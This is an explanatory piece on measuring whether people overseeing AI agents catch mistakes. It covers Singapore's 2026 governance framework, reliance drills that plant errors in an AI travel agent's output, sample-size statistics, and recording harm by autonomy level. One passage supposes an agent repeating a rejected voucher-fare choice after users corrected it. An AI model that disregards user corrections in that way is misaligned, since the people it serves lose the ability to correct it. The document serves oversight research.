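Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy in advance, choosing the points at which a person must approve an action, and giving users the information and training they need. These measures make oversight possible, but an organisation still has to check whether its overseers catch mistakes.

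### What a deployer should measure

The most direct test is to secretly add mistakes to an AI's output and record whether users reject them, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes. A company with an AI travel agent could replace a suitable fare with a voucher fare on the approval screen. It would have to block the purchase whatever the user chose, as the vendor did in the test with 1,053 paid testers, and then restore the original fare.

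The company should also count how many correct results people reject. It needs enough tests for a precise estimate, because if users catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Telling people immediately which errors they missed would also give them the kind of feedback the students needed to calibrate their trust. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff.

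The company also needs to know how often the agent repeats a mistake after a user has corrected it. Suppose 50 travellers complain about voucher fares, and 40 of them later take a trip on which the agent could make the same mistake. If it does so on 6 of those trips, the repeat rate is 15%. Dividing by all later trips would make the rate look lower, because many of them would offer no voucher fares. The company should compare this rate with the rate on similar trips by people who never complained. If the agent picks a voucher fare on 15% of those too, the corrections have had no effect.

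The company should record harm separately for each level of autonomy, such as asking before every action, asking only before irreversible ones, or acting alone. It should also record how serious the harm was and whether anyone could undo it. Users may let the agent act alone mainly on easy trips, so the company should compare similar tasks and, where the stakes are low, assign the levels at random. Even if an agent completes 300 tasks without causing harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%.
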